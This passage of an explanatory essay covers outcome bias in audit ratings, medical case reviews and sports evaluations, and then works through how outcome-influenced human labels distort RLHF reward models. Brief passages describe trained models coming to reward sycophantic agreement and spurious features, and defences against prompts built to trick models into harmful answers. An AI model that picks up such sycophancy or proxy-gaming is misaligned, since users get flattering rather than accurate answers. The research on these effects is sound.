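If a discovery earns three points and a fruitless investigation loses one, a junior who cares only about ratings should investigate only when the chance of a misstatement is above 25%. Many warning signs that deserve a closer look fall below that. If Marshall and colleagues are right that there is no penalty, *b* is zero and any chance of a misstatement justifies investigating, ignoring the effort involved. Juniors might still hold back if they believe there is a penalty.

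In three experiments, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested the obvious solution of rewarding junior auditors for justified work even when they find nothing, and the results were mixed.

The first involved 112 audit seniors, who had worked as auditors for almost three years on average. They imagined that they were auditing a manufacturer for the first time, under a manager who was new to them. In the scenario, they had already questioned the client's depreciation figures, gone over budget and found no misstatement. The manager then rated them as having either "met expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward, or "exceeded expectations", which they do.

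The auditors then checked the sales of the client's sporting goods division. Sales had grown by 9%, but non-financial measures such as the number of customers had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version. They decided whether the sales figure needed more work, knowing that more testing would probably exceed the budget and that the client would object if it proved unnecessary.

Among auditors who hadn't received the reward, 35% asked for more work when the warning sign was minor and 70% when it was severe. Rewarded auditors asked for more work about equally often in both cases, with only 44% doing so when the sign was severe. Fewer of them planned to tell their manager about the severe warning sign (53%, against 79% of unrewarded auditors). They had noticed the mismatch between sales and the other measures, but noticing it didn't make them more likely to act on it.

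The researchers' explanation is that auditors saw the reward as luck that was unlikely to be repeated, and decided not to risk what they had gained. Some of the data fit this. Rewarded auditors thought the evaluation would improve their ranking among their peers, and those who expected a higher ranking were less inclined to ask for more work. They also expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they would themselves.

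But the evidence that the reward backfired is weaker than it sounds. NC State reports that rewarded auditors were less likely to act on red flags, but *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* found no difference between the two groups across all levels of severity. Only about 18 auditors read each version, so the gap between 70% and 44% is about five people and could be due to chance. The explanation also relies on a statistical model in which beliefs about ranking cause auditors to hold back. The researchers randomised the reward but not those beliefs, so something else about the auditors who expected a high ranking could have made them less skeptical.

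The second experiment compared 36 professional auditors with 52 graduate students in accounting. The professionals responded to the reward as those in the first experiment had, but rewarded students became more likely to follow up on warning signs. Brazel interprets this as evidence that auditors learn the reluctance on the job. That is plausible, but the professionals also differed from the students in other ways, such as having worked under real budgets.

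In the third experiment, half of the 71 undergraduate and graduate students were told that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, and the reward increased skepticism more in that half. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer conclude that consistent rewards probably work. But the participants were students, and a single reward had already worked on the students in the second experiment, so this result doesn't show that a consistent supervisor could undo what professionals have learned.

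The evidence from professionals is only correlational. In the first experiment, auditors who expected their own managers to reward costly skepticism said they were more motivated to be skeptical, even without a reward in the scenario (8.53 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for the rest). Consistency may also be hard to provide in practice. The paper cites research showing that about half of the hours charged to an engagement come from people who weren't on it the year before, so many juniors work for supervisors they don't know.

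Supervisors may also adapt to expected evaluations. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* describes a study of which supervisors reward skepticism that finds nothing. The junior auditor got better ratings from supervisors who believed their own audit partner would view the skepticism favourably, from those who were better at suspending judgment, and from those used to consulting senior colleagues. The researchers examined 19 characteristics, so they could expect about one to reach the usual significance threshold by chance. An earlier analysis of what appears to be the same survey found no effect of a supervisor's general skepticism.

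None of these experiments directly tested whether grading by results makes auditors investigate less. They varied whether an auditor received a reward after finding nothing, not whether the firm judged its staff by outcomes. In a survey that Schaefer and Brazel describe, auditors reported that pressure to stay within a time budget reduces skepticism and that regulators' inspections increase it, but tight budgets could reduce skepticism even under a supervisor who ignored outcomes. The effect of grading by results would be difficult to measure in real audits. If a junior finds a misstatement, the audit file records the correction, but an investigation that finds nothing may leave little for others to see, and one that the junior decides not to start may leave no record.

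## Evidence from real case reviews and performance ratings

Researchers running an experiment assign a case's outcome at random, but in a real hospital the outcome depends partly on the decision under review, because poor care harms more patients than good care does. A committee may therefore be right to give lower marks to care that ended in death, so comparing its marks for patients who died and patients who lived is not enough to measure outcome bias. Researchers can still study which cases reviewers see, how much reviewers agree, and what happens to ratings when the result depends on luck.

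### Which cases reviewers see

Reviewers seldom read about cases that ended well. Malpractice claims start with an injury, including all the claims in which Caplan and colleagues switched the outcomes. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) took its cases from a national database of mishaps. Te (2021) explains in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement* that the United Kingdom requires hospitals to evaluate their care by reviewing case notes. Many of these reviews cover patients who died.

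Reviewing the cases of patients who died is a sensible use of reviewers' time. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, suppose that these patients' notes contain more serious errors than most. But they add that preventable deaths are probably few compared with inevitable ones, so a reviewer who expects to find a fatal mistake in each file will usually be wrong.

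### How far reviewers agree

In the 1988 study of mishaps, 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and judged whether the care was appropriate, whether someone had made an error and whether better monitoring would have prevented the mishap. They agreed more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.0001), and the paper concluded that the profession was well placed to develop shared standards of care. But with that many reviewers and reports, even slight agreement could produce a *p*-value this small, so it doesn't show how much they agreed. Previous experience of reviewing mishaps made no apparent difference to agreement, though this doesn't tell us whether experienced reviewers rely less on the outcome.

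Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996) measured agreement between reviewers in *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*. Thirty anesthesiologists reviewed 103 malpractice claims, with two independently judging each claim. The pairs agreed on 62% of the claims (kappa = 0.37).

Knowing the outcome can itself produce agreement between reviewers, as Cheney suspected. Suppose that half of the claims involve temporary injuries and half permanent ones, that reviewers approve of the care in 70% of the first half and 39% of the second (the 31-point gap that Caplan and colleagues measured), and that nothing else about a claim makes two reviewers more likely to agree. They would agree on 55% of the claims, compared with 50% by chance, for a kappa of about 0.10. Real reviewers agreed much more than that, so the severity of the injury probably explains only a small part of their agreement.

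Manaseki-Holland and colleagues analysed two sets of death reviews. In the British set, 22 hospital consultants wrote 653 reviews of 191 patients over 65 admitted with breathing problems. In the American set, 13 physicians wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths in veterans' hospitals. All the reviewers had training, and they rated how preventable each death was both on a five-point scale, from "definitely" to "definitely not", and as a percentage.

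On the five-point scale, differences between the cases accounted for only 27% of the variation in the British ratings and 23% in the American ones. Another 14% and 17% came from some reviewers being harsher overall than others. The rest came from reviewers disagreeing about particular cases or rating inconsistently. No reviewer rated the same notes twice, so the researchers couldn't separate these two causes.

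A standard formula shows how reliability improves when several independent reviewers rate a case and someone averages their ratings. If a single review has reliability $R_1$, the average of $n$ reviews has reliability

$$R_n=\frac{nR_1}{1+(n-1)R_1}$$

If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, it takes 12 reviews of the same case to reach 0.8, the level Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a decision about an individual death. Few hospitals could do that for every case.

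This unreliability matters most when reviewers judge care most harshly. In about 9% of the British ratings, the reviewer judged the death probably or definitely preventable. When the researchers used a statistical model to remove the disagreement between reviewers, fewer than 1% of deaths fell into that category. So when a reviewer blamed a death on poor care, a typical colleague would usually have disagreed.

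Low agreement between reviewers leaves room for the outcome to influence their verdicts. A reviewer who can't tell from the notes whether the care was good may rely on the death, which is always in the file. Gupta and colleagues found the largest outcome effects in cases of intermediate quality, where reviewers are presumably least sure. But disagreement alone isn't evidence of outcome bias. Te examined reviewers' attitudes and backgrounds as well as features of the cases, and much of the disagreement remained unexplained.

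The statistics on agreement also can't detect an error that all the reviewers share. The British reviewers estimated, on average, that better care would have had a 17.5% chance of preventing the death. If knowing about the death had added 8 percentage points to every estimate, the true average would be 9.5%, but the reliability would still be 0.27, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change how much the ratings vary.

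Manaseki-Holland and colleagues recognise this problem and argue against using the ratings to count preventable deaths. They would instead ask reviewers how good the care was and use the answers to compare hospitals over time. That is reasonable when all the patients have died, because reviewers' shared reaction to death should affect each hospital's marks similarly. The marks would still not be comparable with those for patients who survived.

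### What survivors add

A review that includes survivors can show whether the faults found in fatal cases are also common when patients live. Vollam, Gustafson and colleagues (2021), in *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care*, reviewed the care of 300 patients who left intensive care for an ordinary ward at three English hospitals and died before going home. Two nurses and a physiotherapist wrote a short account of each stage of care, scored it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and then judged whether the death was avoidable. They also reviewed the care of 20 survivors. The table omits 50 patients who left intensive care to receive end-of-life care.

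| Patients | Number | Poor or very poor care overall |
|---|---|---|
| Died, with some chance that the death was avoidable | 65 | 71% |
| Died, with no chance that it was avoidable | 185 | 9% |
| All deaths | 250 | 25% |
| Survivors | 20 | 40% |

Reviewers took the problems they had found into account when they judged whether a death was avoidable, so some of the association between poor care and avoidable deaths in the first two rows was built into the method. Survivors' care received poor ratings more often than the care of patients who died, so a poor rating was not a distinctive feature of fatal cases.

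This doesn't show that the reviewers were free of outcome bias. They may still have been harsher about the deaths than they would have been about identical care that a patient survived. The survivors were a convenience sample of people the team had interviewed for another part of the project, and with only 20 of them, the true rate of poor care could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. They also spent longer on the ward, with a median of 15.5 days compared with 9 for those who died, which left more time for something to go wrong. The reviewers recorded 39 harmful problems among the 20 survivors, or about two each, and 279 among the 250 deaths, or about one each. The ratio between these rates is roughly the same as the ratio between the median lengths of stay.

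Agreement was much higher than in the other death reviews, with a kappa of 0.77 for 15 cases that two reviewers scored separately. The measures aren't directly comparable, but part of the difference may be because two of the reviewers had first worked through ten cases together and discussed their scores. Such practice can help reviewers apply a standard consistently, but they may also learn the same mistakes. All the reviewers knew who had died. Vollam and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias but argue that hiding the likely outcome would mean removing information that reviewers need.

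### When the decision causes the outcome

A decision can sometimes produce the result that later seems to justify it. A patient resuscitated after a cardiac arrest may remain in a coma. If the doctors think recovery is very unlikely, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which appears to confirm the prediction.

In this situation, the death is almost no evidence of whether the prediction was right, because a patient who depends on life support will almost certainly die without it, whether or not recovery was possible. The last fraction in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, and a reviewer should be no more confident in the prediction after the death than before it.

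Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, including Fischhoff, asked experts what might have happened if treatment had continued in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025). The study covered 2,391 patients at one American centre, including 1,431 who had died and whose potential to recover was unclear. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these 1,431 because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, but the researchers included them because doctors might have limited their treatment too.

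Working in groups of three or four, 38 specialists reviewed the cases using brain scans and other original data. Each specialist independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), including 227 (16% of all cases) in which every specialist did. In the other 518 cases (36%), they all put it below 1%.

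A case counted toward the 64% if even one expert in the group saw a chance of recovery, so larger groups would probably have produced a higher figure. The typical estimate of that chance was below 1%, and in 86% of cases every expert put it below 10%, so the 64% figure does not mean that most of these patients could have been saved. A small chance of recovery also doesn't make it wrong to withdraw treatment, since a family may reasonably decide that the patient would not have wanted to continue. The study does show that experts often doubted that death had been certain, even though a patient's death can make it seem so.

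The experts knew that these patients had died, which could have made recovery seem less likely than it was. Elmer and colleagues also gave them 30 cases in which the patient had recovered, with the outcome hidden. The experts did well on these, typically putting the chance of recovery above 50%. But we can't tell from this how much knowing about a death lowered the other estimates, because the patients who recovered had been in better condition from the start. Their hearts had typically stopped for 11 minutes, compared with 22 in the uncertain cases. A direct test would also have hidden the outcome for some of the patients who died.

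The uncertainty is large enough to affect medical research. The share of the whole group that had a good outcome is 26% if researchers count all 1,431 uncertain cases as patients who could not have recovered, and 86% if they count them as patients who might have. Both assumptions are extreme, but the usual practice is close to the first. Doctors who learn from the resulting statistics may become more pessimistic and withdraw support from similar patients, whose deaths then appear to confirm that pessimism.

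### When luck decides the result

Sport offers better natural experiments than medicine, because a ball's bounce can change a result without changing the quality of the play. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compares football shots that hit the frame of the goal and went in with shots from similar places on the pitch that hit the frame and stayed out. In an article for The Conversation, Gauriot and Page put the number of shots at more than 13,000.

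According to Page's employer, the University of Technology Sydney (2019), players who scored and players who didn't had performed equally well on average. But journalists and fans rated the scorers higher, and the scorers got more playing time in the next match. A lucky goal helped most when it decided the match or when the player was not yet established.

Goals win matches, so a journalist who rates a player's contribution may fairly count one that went in off the post. Like the word "decision", a performance rating can cover the whole event, including luck. Playing time is harder to explain this way, because the manager is choosing a team for the next match and a lucky bounce is weak evidence of who will play well. But managers may believe scoring gives a player confidence, or they may want to please the fans.

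Penalty shootouts avoid part of this problem. A shootout settles a match that is level after normal play, and research suggests that its result is unrelated to how well the teams played beforehand. Kausel, Ventura and Rodriguez (2019), in *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance*, analysed the ratings that reporters for the website Goal gave 1,157 players in 43 matches. Players on the winning side got higher ratings, even when the researchers left out everyone who had taken part in the shootout and counted only players who had done nothing to win or lose it. However, everyone on a team shares the same result, so the ratings reflect only 43 separate shootouts.

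*Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026) uses more than 76,000 shots from seven European football leagues to compare those that only just went in with those that only just missed. Narrowly scoring raised a player's rating by 0.57 standard deviations. The ratings came from FotMob, which calculates them from match statistics with its own algorithm, so a goal may raise the rating by design.

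The increase was 0.81 standard deviations for light-skinned players and 0.45 for dark-skinned players. A goal is worth the same whoever scores it, so its value can't justify that difference. Journalists' ratings showed nearly the same pattern. The algorithm's formula is secret, but Woo-Mora and Kamel infer from this similarity that it inherited the pattern from human judgments. If they are right, subtracting a fixed amount from every lucky player's rating would not remove the unfairness between players.

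#### Narrow wins and losses

Coaches also have to judge their own decisions. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, used 5,661 American football games to see whether coaches changed their tactics more after narrow losses than after narrow wins. They started from a model of a coach who is unsure whether the current strategy is right. Leaving aside the chance that circumstances change between games, the coach's odds after a game are

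$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{game})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{game})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{margin}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{margin}\mid\text{wrong})}\times k$$

The margin is the difference between the two teams' scores, so anyone who knows it also knows who won. Because the result adds no further information, *k* is 1 for a fair coach. A biased coach counts the result again, so *k* is above 1 after a win and below 1 after a loss. Suppose a game is so close that a fair coach would still think the strategy had a 50% chance of being right. If *k* is 1.5 after a win and 1/1.5 after a loss, a biased coach would put the chance at 60% after winning by a point and 40% after losing by one.

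The researchers found the sudden jump in strategy changes that the model predicts at the line between winning and losing. Coaches were more likely to keep their balance of passing and running plays after a narrow win than after a narrow loss. They also changed their attacking tactics in response to how well the defence had played.

The published version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* applies the same test to professional basketball. *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the paper's authors, reports that in more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU, the authors' university, reports a larger difference, with coaches changing the line-up a quarter of the time after narrow wins and a third of the time after narrow losses. The two accounts may define a close game differently.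 Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had almost the same record in the five games before and the five after.

Coaches also responded to how accurately their opponents shot free throws, which a defending team can't block. If the opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain as a response to something the coach could have controlled, because betting odds barely predicted which team would be luckier with free throws.

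A coach might change the line-up after a loss without believing the original was wrong. Lefgren and Platt found in other work that teams fire coaches for results the coaches can't control, so a coach may make changes to look responsive. Lefgren and colleagues cite an experiment with students, who had no such employer to satisfy. Most chose the investment with the clearly higher expected return. When they chose again, 23% of those who had been unlucky switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had been lucky.

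*Replication* (2023) reproduced the basketball result in the men's professional league and found the same jump in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. The effect had weakened over time in some of these settings.

*When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) comes closest to an ordinary workplace review because it examines how professional football coaches rated their own players. Coaches gave much lower ratings after narrow losses than after narrow wins, and the players' turnover tripled. The result affected ratings more for high performers and when coaches had to supplement less complete performance statistics with their own judgment. If the same is true in hospitals, reviewers are likely to rely on the outcome most when the case notes leave out what the doctor saw and considered.

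## A worked calculation of how outcome-influenced labels change a reward model

The experiments and natural comparisons so far concern how an outcome changes individual verdicts. A reward model learns from thousands of verdicts, and some of their errors may cancel out. The calculation in this section illustrates which ones do, using numbers from doctors in an experiment rather than from people labelling data for a model.

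Suppose reviewers label a decision either adequate or inadequate. Let *q* be the blind rating, the percentage who would call it adequate without knowing the outcome. A good result raises that percentage by *g* points, and a bad result lowers it by *h* points. If the chance of a bad result is *p*, and the dataset contains good and bad results in their natural proportions, the average label is

$$(1-p)(q+g)+p(q-h)=q+g(1-p)-hp$$

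The bias is everything after *q*, and it disappears only when

$$p=\frac{g}{g+h}$$

With a lift of 10 points and a penalty of 30, for example, the break-even point is a 25% chance of a bad result. The average label is too generous below that point and too harsh above it. It is too harsh because a blind reviewer already considers the risk when judging whether the decision was adequate, and the penalties for bad results then lower the label for the same risk again.

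The break-even point matters less if developers use the reward model to choose between decisions. Suppose two decisions have the same blind rating, but one concerns a sicker patient and has a 20% chance of ending badly, compared with 5% for the other. With the same lift and penalty, the average label is 8 points too high for the safer decision and 2 points too high for the riskier one, so the reward model learns to score the riskier decision 6 points lower. That gap is always *g* + *h* times the difference in risk, whether the risks are above or below the break-even point.

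### The Dutch figures

The Dutch vignette experiment provides all four numbers for the three cases where the ending made a difference. The table sets *p* to the average estimate from physicians who read no ending.

| Case | Lift *g* | Penalty *h* | Chance of a bad result *p* | Break-even *p* | Blind rating *q* | Average label, all results | Average label, bad results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
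| Abdominal pain | 4 | 40 | 14.9% | 9% | 84% | 81% | 44% |
| Trauma | 12 | 22 | 32.1% | 35% | 31% | 32% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 16 | 3 | 49.2% | 84% | 8% | 15% | 5% |

When the dataset includes all outcomes, the errors largely cancel in two of the cases. A bad outcome lowers the rating of the abdominal pain care by 40 points, but bad outcomes are uncommon, so the average label is only about 3 points too low. The trauma label is about 1 point too high. The chest pain label nearly doubles, because about half of these patients do well and their recoveries make poor care look acceptable. A reward model trained on these labels would rate poor care a little too highly.

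If reviewers see only the cases that ended badly, the abdominal pain label falls to 44%, so care that most physicians would accept is labeled as care that most would reject. The reviewers in the last two columns are equally biased, and the 37-point difference comes entirely from which cases they read. Selection can therefore matter more than the bias of a single reviewer. It lowers the label only when reviewers have outcome bias, because reviewers who ignored the outcome would rate the same care 84% whichever cases they read. Selection also doesn't make every label worse, since for chest pain it moves the label from 15% to 5%, which is closer to the blind rating.

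The three cases stay in the same order, but the gap between the trauma care and the chest pain care shrinks from 23 points to 4. A reward model would have much less signal for telling mediocre care from poor care.

Partial selection has a large effect too. If a bad result makes a case ten times as likely to reach a reviewer, bad results make up 64% of the abdominal pain reviews instead of 15%, and the average label is 60%.

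### What the figures assume

Each version of a case had few readers, so small differences in the table mean little. For the abdominal pain care, Plaum and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 91% for the blind rating and 78% to 94% for the rating after a good ending. The true increase could easily be zero, and the 3-point and 1-point errors are well within the range of chance. The fall to 44% is much better supported, with an interval of 33% to 57%.

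The chances of a bad result are physicians' guesses, not recorded frequencies. If abdominal pain like this ended badly 5% of the time, the average label would be 86%. If it ended badly 30% of the time, the average would be 75%. The column for bad results only would stay the same, since it doesn't use *p*.

The model also uses a fixed lift and penalty for each case, but a real penalty would vary with the harm, as it did among the anesthesiologists. Professional data labelers may react to outcomes more or less strongly than Dutch emergency physicians.

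The most disputable assumption is that the blind rating is the right target. In real records, unlike in the experiment, a bad result can be fair evidence of poor care. Part of *g* and *h* would then be correct, and removing both entirely would make the labels worse. *RLHS* (2025) goes further, arguing that giving human evaluators hindsight generally makes the trained model serve them better.

### The same care in a pairwise comparison

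Developers who collect comparisons instead of ratings usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a reviewer prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here *r* is the score that the reward model gives each answer. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the reviewers' choices as closely as possible. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other.

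Suppose a developer builds comparisons from separate reviews. One physician reads the abdominal pain case with a good ending, and another reads the same care with a bad ending. If only one of them approves of the care, that physician's version wins. The good ending wins in 0.88 × 0.56, or 49%, of pairs, and the bad ending wins in 0.12 × 0.44, or 5%. The good ending therefore wins about 90% of the pairs in which the physicians disagree. This gives a Bradley-Terry gap of about 2.2, but the gap should be zero because the care is the same.

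The same calculation on blind ratings gives a gap of about 2.5 between the good abdominal pain care and the below-average trauma care. The effect of a lucky outcome is almost as large as that difference in quality.

Leaving out the pairs in which the physicians agree makes the gap larger. If a coin flip settled those pairs, which are 45% of the total, the version with the good ending would win 72% of the time and the gap would be 0.9. A single physician comparing the two versions side by side would probably notice that the care was identical and might call it a tie, as Baron and Hershey's participants often did.

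### Outcomes in the input and outcomes only in the label

The effect of these labels on a reward model depends on whether its input includes the outcome. If the input is a trajectory that ends in a failed test, or a case file that ends with an autopsy, the reward model can learn the bias directly and score decisions higher when they turned out well. This may do little harm if developers later use the model only to score advice whose results nobody knows yet. They can measure the bias by changing the ending of a case and checking whether the score changes.

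Often the reviewer knows the outcome but the reward model's input omits it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but is missing from the input. Without seeing the outcome, a reward model can still learn to mark down anything in the input that predicts a bad one, such as an older patient, an unusual symptom or a risky treatment. If emergency surgery ends badly more often than waiting does, recommendations to operate will get lower average labels, even where reviewers who didn't know the outcome would rate the two equally. The part of the outcome that nothing in the input predicts adds noise, so identical decisions get different labels.

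Training the reward model on ratings can move it in the opposite direction from training it on comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by standard regression converges on the average over the hidden context. Here the hidden context is the outcome, so the model converges on the average label calculated above. A model fitted to comparisons instead ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that reviewers prefer an option to the alternatives. The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same pattern of noise to every option, but outcomes add different patterns because some decisions are riskier than others.

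If reviewers always rate a cautious decision 70 out of 100, and rate a bold one 75 when it succeeds (90% of the time) and 10 when it fails, the bold decision averages 68.5. A reward model trained on these ratings scores the cautious decision higher. But when reviewers who know the results compare the two directly, the bold decision wins 90% of the time, so a model trained on the comparisons scores it higher. This happens because a disastrous failure counts as one lost comparison, the same as a narrow defeat. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the ranking by average rating.

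Their method for detecting hidden context trains the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but the input didn't record which criterion was used. The input explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 77% and 89% when they trained on only one kind of label. They then scored answers by the bottom of the predicted range to guard against prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A standard reward model favoured the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the most cautious version of their method.

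That precaution would probably backfire with outcome-influenced labels. The low end of the range for the abdominal pain care is close to the rating that care gets after a bad outcome, so a reward model that used the low end of each range would score every risky decision roughly as if it had failed.

### What more data removes

Averaging over more cases can remove the noise from luck. Even if enough physicians reviewed each abdominal pain case to average out their disagreements, the ratings of single cases would still vary with the outcome, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The standard deviation of the average rating falls to about 1.6 points over 100 such cases and is negligible over 10,000.

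The extra data has to be new cases, though. Adding reviewers to a single case doesn't help, because they all know the same ending, and their average settles at 88% if it was good or 44% if it was bad. Adding cases with all kinds of results brings the average to 81%, and adding only cases that ended badly brings it to 44%. None of these averages converges on the blind rating of 84%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for a different bias. They propose that distressing work may change which answers raters prefer. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from affected raters, whose preferences shift by *δ*, the average shifts by *fδ* however many labels there are. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so it doesn't show that such a shift occurs. The arithmetic holds for any bias that pushes labels in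 a consistent direction.

Reward models can tolerate some random label errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), models trained with 25% of their labels corrupted at random performed about as well as models trained on clean labels, though models trained on entirely random labels learned essentially nothing. But errors in preference data are rarely spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

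Consistent errors are far more damaging. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) took test questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases and paired a correct answer to each with a biased one. They simulated biased reviewers by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model. The language model gave the correct answer 42% of the time before training and less than 2% of the time afterwards. When only half of the labels were biased, the trained model gave the correct answer 48% of the time. Training on the three-to-one labels therefore led the model to give the majority's answer almost every time, rather than three times out of four.

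The mathematics of training explains how this can happen. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength *λ*, that keeps the model in training close to its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that in the ideal case, an error of Δ*r* in the gap between two scores multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

If blind reviewers rate two treatments equally at 84%, but one ends badly 5% of the time and the other 30%, the lift and penalty from the abdominal pain case give them average labels of 86% and 75%. That is a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.7. Training doubles the odds of recommending the safer treatment if *λ* is 1, and multiplies them by about 17 if *λ* is 0.25. Real training doesn't reach this ideal point, so the numbers show only how quickly a modest error can grow.

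*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same danger by splitting a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part that reviewers happened to reward. In one example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked accurate beforehand. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines reviewers who favour answers that agree with the user. In its idealised analysis, which has no sampling error, the reward model still learns to reward agreement.

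A small number of blind ratings can do what more outcome-influenced ones can't. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, study the similar problem of combining a few trusted human labels with many biased labels from a language model. Adding biased labels reduces the random error but leaves the bias, while relying only on the trusted labels removes the bias but leaves a lot of random error. If the biased set is very large and the two kinds of label are uncorrelated, the best weight for the trusted set is

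$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+V/n}$$

where *B* is the bias, *V* is the variance of a single trusted label and *n* is the number of trusted labels. Frankel and colleagues derive this for the steps of training, but it works for simple averages too. With 50 blind ratings of the abdominal pain care, the weight is about 20% if the large set includes all results, because the 3-point bias is smaller than the random error in 50 ratings. If the large set includes only bad results, the bias is 40 points and the weight is 98%. Blind ratings are therefore worth most to a developer whose cases come from complaints, incidents or failures.

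### Correcting for the reviewer's bias

A developer who knew exactly how outcomes influence reviewers could try to subtract the effect. In the label model, this requires knowing each decision's risk as well as the lift and the penalty. With the abdominal pain values, an average label of 80% could mean a blind rating of 78% for a decision with a 5% risk, or 89% for one with a 30% risk. Collecting more labels won't show which is right. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies the general problem of how much of the true reward remains undetermined even when a developer knows precisely what the evaluator believes.

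A cruder correction is to treat reviewers as less reliable. Many versions of the Bradley-Terry model multiply the score gap by a number *β*, often called rationality, and a low *β* means that choices are only weak evidence of what people value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people moving through a grid in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They found that estimating *β* from data gave better results than assuming a standard value when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on extreme events, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Hindsight bias also distorts judgments of probability, so this correction may not help with it either. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating *β* did more harm than underestimating it, because it gives people's mistakes too much weight.

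With plenty of data, a single value of *β* mostly rescales the scores without changing their order. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values from 0.1 to 1 on their biased labels, and all failed about equally badly. They did much better when they had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias and gave suspect choices less weight, which raised the share of correct answers to 68%. But the gain depended on recognising the bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the AI judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point for the four on which its accuracy was below 55%. Outcome bias could easily be among those four, since van Sassen and colleagues found that nearly all of their supervisors' criticism concerned process, whichever ending they had read.

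Researchers disagree about how much harm an imperfect model of the human judge does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when a system infers what people want from their actions, a tiny error in its assumed model of human behaviour can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. But the proof needs a contrived person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the system observed. Under a smoothness condition on how choices respond to rewards, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In simulations, and in a spacecraft-landing game with demonstrations from ten people, better models of the person led to more accurate rewards.

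Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, because two functions with tiny values can be almost identical numerically but rank all the options in opposite orders. When Skalse and Abate measure error by how options rank, they find that even a very small mistake about, for example, how much people discount the future can allow a large error in the reward. The two sets of results can both be right, because Skalse and Abate study what a method can guarantee in the worst case, while the experiments by Hong and colleagues show what happened in a few ordinary cases.

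Both papers are about learning from actions, not from labels, but their disagreement also applies to labels. In the label model, halving the lift and the penalty halves the bias, as the optimistic view would suggest. Whether the remaining bias matters depends on how close the options are. An error of 3 points can reverse the order of two treatments with blind ratings of 84% and 82%, but not of two rated 84% and 31%. Near ties are probably common in training, because a reward model often has to rank answers from the same language model to the same question.

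## How error labels for AI systems are collected

People who label the errors of AI agents often review only failed runs, much as a hospital committee might review only deaths. Developers give them these runs and ask what went wrong. Many of the runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several language models take turns on a task, each with its own job, such as planning, browsing the web or writing code. When the system gives a wrong answer, its developers want to know which agent to fix.

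### One agent and one step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset that several later ones follow closely. They ran 127 multi-agent systems on questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation, and kept only the runs that failed. Three experts in AI agents then labeled 184 logs.

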